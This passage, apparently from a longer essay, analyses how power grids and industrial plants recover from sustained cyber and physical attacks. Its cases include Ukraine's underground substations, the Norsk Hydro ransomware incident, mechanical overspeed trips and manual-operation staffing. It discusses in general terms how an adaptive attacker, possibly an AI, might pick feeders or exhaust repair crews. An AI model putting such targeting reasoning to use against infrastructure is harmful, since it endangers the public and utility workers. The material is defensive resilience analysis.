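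Ukraine has begun moving substations underground. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* (2026) reports that Ukrenergo had secured one in a concrete bunker and was working on a second. Each costs tens of millions of dollars, and the company has nearly 100 key substations. At $30 million apiece, burying 100 would cost $3 billion, ten times what Ukrenergo had spent on concrete shields for more than half of its transformers.

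In Zaporizhzhia, the regional authorities were burying two more, which local media also called the country's first. Delo.ua reported that builders aimed to finish in October 2026, but DSnews reported that they were still building on 28 October. The region's governor, Ivan Fedorov, told Radio Svoboda that surface shelters can stop a Shahed drone, but that Russia would turn to heavier weapons once it saw drones failing. A bunker is meant to withstand those weapons, but it doesn't keep an intruder out of the substation's control system.

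### Attacking an improvised grid

An improvised network is hard to attack remotely. A cable lying in a street has no network address, and an AI that had studied a utility's drawings would find they no longer matched the grid. Each workaround is also different, so an attacker that learned to disrupt one would learn little about the next.

Crews also lack accurate drawings, so they have to remember which lines are live and tell the next shift, and a mistake can kill someone. They therefore depend more on radios and telephones just when those may be failing. The National Research Council mentions a utility whose fallback is to relay radio messages through a hovering helicopter, but also warns that different agencies' radios may not work together. An attacker who can keep causing small faults can also keep crews tired, which makes mistakes more likely.

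An improvised grid also has less spare capacity to absorb another attack. Suppose a network with 16 feeders needs nine at peak demand. If it loses six, as one of Con Edison's networks did, ten remain and customers notice nothing. If an attacker then disables two more, operators have to start cutting customers off. The second attack can do more harm than the first by disabling a third as many feeders. However, the attacker has to know which feeders matter now, and one who can see only the company's old records may choose the wrong ones.

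### Hand-operated equipment and physical safeguards

Workers can open and close many breakers by hand at the substation, and turn many water valves with a wheel or key. A switch that physically disconnects the remote controls stops an intruder from undoing the work, as it did for the motor in Booz Allen's laboratory. This equipment lets a utility restore some service before specialists finish checking its computers.

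In New York in 2001, broken mains cut the water pressure near the World Trade Center to about a third of normal. Between about 6 p.m. and 2 a.m., crews closed valves around the damage and restored pressure outside the area. Fireboats meanwhile pumped two to four times as much water from the Hudson as firefighters got from the mains near the site. But O'Rourke and colleagues also report that some valves in the city's main water tunnels had gone unused for so many years that nobody tried to operate them for fear they would malfunction.

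Other safeguards need neither software nor an operator. A fuse melts when the current is too high, and a relief valve opens when pressure overcomes a spring. On some turbines, a spring holds a small bolt inside the shaft. If the turbine spins about 10% too fast, the bolt flies outwards and triggers a mechanism that shuts off the steam supply. False readings sent to the control room by an intruder don't affect the bolt. Digital safety systems don't offer the same assurance. In 2017, intruders got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and the plant shut down when the intruders' code malfunctioned.

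Physical safeguards can limit an attack that would have destroyed equipment to an ordinary shutdown. In the earlier example with 20 spare transformers, losing 60 led to a mean wait of 108 weeks. If safeguards saved 50 of the 60, utilities would replace the other ten from stock in four weeks. Customers might still lose power at all 60 sites, but at 50 of them crews would only need to inspect and reconnect the transformer.

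Idaho National Laboratory has developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering for deciding where to put such safeguards. A company using it assumes that a determined attacker will get in, and first identifies the few outcomes it could not tolerate, such as losing several large transformers. Engineers then map the equipment, software, suppliers and staff involved, and work out what an attacker would need in order to cause each outcome. Finally, they change the design so that the attack fails, for example by removing a remote connection or adding a mechanical trip.

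This method is well suited to defending against an attacker whose techniques keep changing, because a relief valve works the same way whether a person or an AI caused the pressure. But it protects only against outcomes the engineers thought of, and many of its fixes require people to travel to sites they used to control remotely. There is also little public evidence comparing outages at companies that have adopted it with outages elsewhere. An attacker who can't destroy equipment might still make the safeguards shut it down repeatedly, causing short outages.

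### Norsk Hydro's return to paper

In March 2019 ransomware hit about 22,000 computers at 170 sites of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay the ransom and disconnected its plants from the network. Many plants carried on with paper orders and manual controls, and retired workers returned to help at some plants.

How well this worked depended on the product. The smelters, where metal can solidify if production stops for too long, kept running close to normally with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shaped parts reached 70–80% of normal output within about a week, but its building products unit was almost at a standstill. Hydro took months to restore its computer systems, and estimated that it lost about 550–650 million kroner in the first half of the year.

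Most of Hydro's production therefore recovered long before its computers, the opposite of what happened at Jaguar Land Rover. A car factory is much harder to run on paper than a smelter, because it needs thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, while a smelter makes a fairly uniform product. Power grids are more like smelters in this respect, though they leave people less time to react.

Hydro also had advantages that an adaptive attacker could try to remove. Electricity and telephones still worked, suppliers were unharmed, and the criminals mainly wanted money. They didn't attack the plants' machinery while staff were running it by hand. If they had, workers would have needed to isolate the machines from the network as well as from the office computers, which is possible where manual controls don't pass through the same software.

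### Who would operate it by hand?

Switching power back on by hand takes far fewer people than running a grid by hand for weeks. Suppose a utility has 100 substations and each needs an hour of driving and switching. Twenty crews of two could visit them all in five hours, close to the six hours that Ukrainian crews took in 2015. But keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 4.2 people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works 40. The utility would need 420 people for this alone, or 840 if safety rules required pairs.

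Few utilities have that many trained people to spare. The US Department of Energy's 2017 review of the electricity system estimated that about a quarter of utility workers would be ready to retire within five years. Retirees can return in an emergency, as Hydro's did, but only while they still remember the work and the utility still uses the equipment they knew. At the National Academies workshop, Bob Blakley worried that reliance on AI could leave staff unable to fix a broken system or do its tasks themselves.

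Practice can preserve these skills. Blakley said most large banks rehearse recovery at several scales, from a single application to the entire firm. Electricity companies can practice by running a few substations in manual mode for a day, though this could cause the outages they want to avoid. An exercise also ends on schedule, so it doesn't show whether the staff could carry on for a month.

### Delays that need not recur

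Puerto Rico took eleven months to restore power after Hurricane Maria, partly because of bad administration. Its public power company had sought bankruptcy protection two months before the storm, with about $9 billion in debt and a neglected grid. It hired Whitefish Energy, a Montana firm that had two full-time employees when the storm hit, under a $300 million contract instead of immediately asking mainland utilities for mutual aid. The governor had the contract cancelled amid a scandal, and the utility asked for mutual aid about six weeks after the storm. In Florida, Hurricane Irma had cut power to about 4.4 million Florida Power & Light customers ten days before Maria reached Puerto Rico, and the company reconnected nearly all of them in about ten days.

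Better administration would have closed only part of the gap, because Maria did more damage and the island was harder for outside crews to reach. If mutual aid had started six weeks earlier and everything else had taken as long as it did, the last customers would still have waited more than nine months. Problems with money and materials also caused delays, so prompt funding might have saved more time. A well-run utility that was attacked could reasonably expect to recover faster than Puerto Rico did, but a national emergency could also lead to rushed contracts and empty budgets in places that are normally well managed.

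Emergencies make people work faster, too. Con Edison opened its replacement substation in less than eight months. Louis Rana, who oversaw the restoration, said this normally takes two to three years, so an estimate based on normal construction times would have been several times too long. However, Con Edison used transformers ordered for another project and an existing building with five vacant bays and cables already in place. A company replacing ten substations at once would soon run out of transformers to divert and vacant space to use.

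In a National Academies publication, the engineer John Kassakian similarly considers utilities relatively well prepared for dispersed, limited and uncoordinated physical attacks, but he thinks a widespread coordinated attack would be much more challenging.

Companies also prepare better after a disaster. AT&T had already rehearsed for the loss of a site before 2001, and it used trailers preloaded with equipment to restore service to its few remaining customers near the World Trade Center. Afterwards it spread its replacement equipment among remote locations. Danzig argued at the National Academies workshop that going through recovery often makes people adapt to problems routinely.

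Learning can greatly change the outcome of repeated attacks. In the earlier example, a substation that took ten days to repair and was attacked ten days after each restoration worked half the time. If crews finish each repair 10% faster than the one before, they need only about 3.5 days after ten more repairs, and the substation then works 74% of the time. But if the attacker also learns, and attacks 3.5 days after each restoration, the substation works only half the time again. Crews also need parts, so a shortage could make the eleventh repair the slowest.
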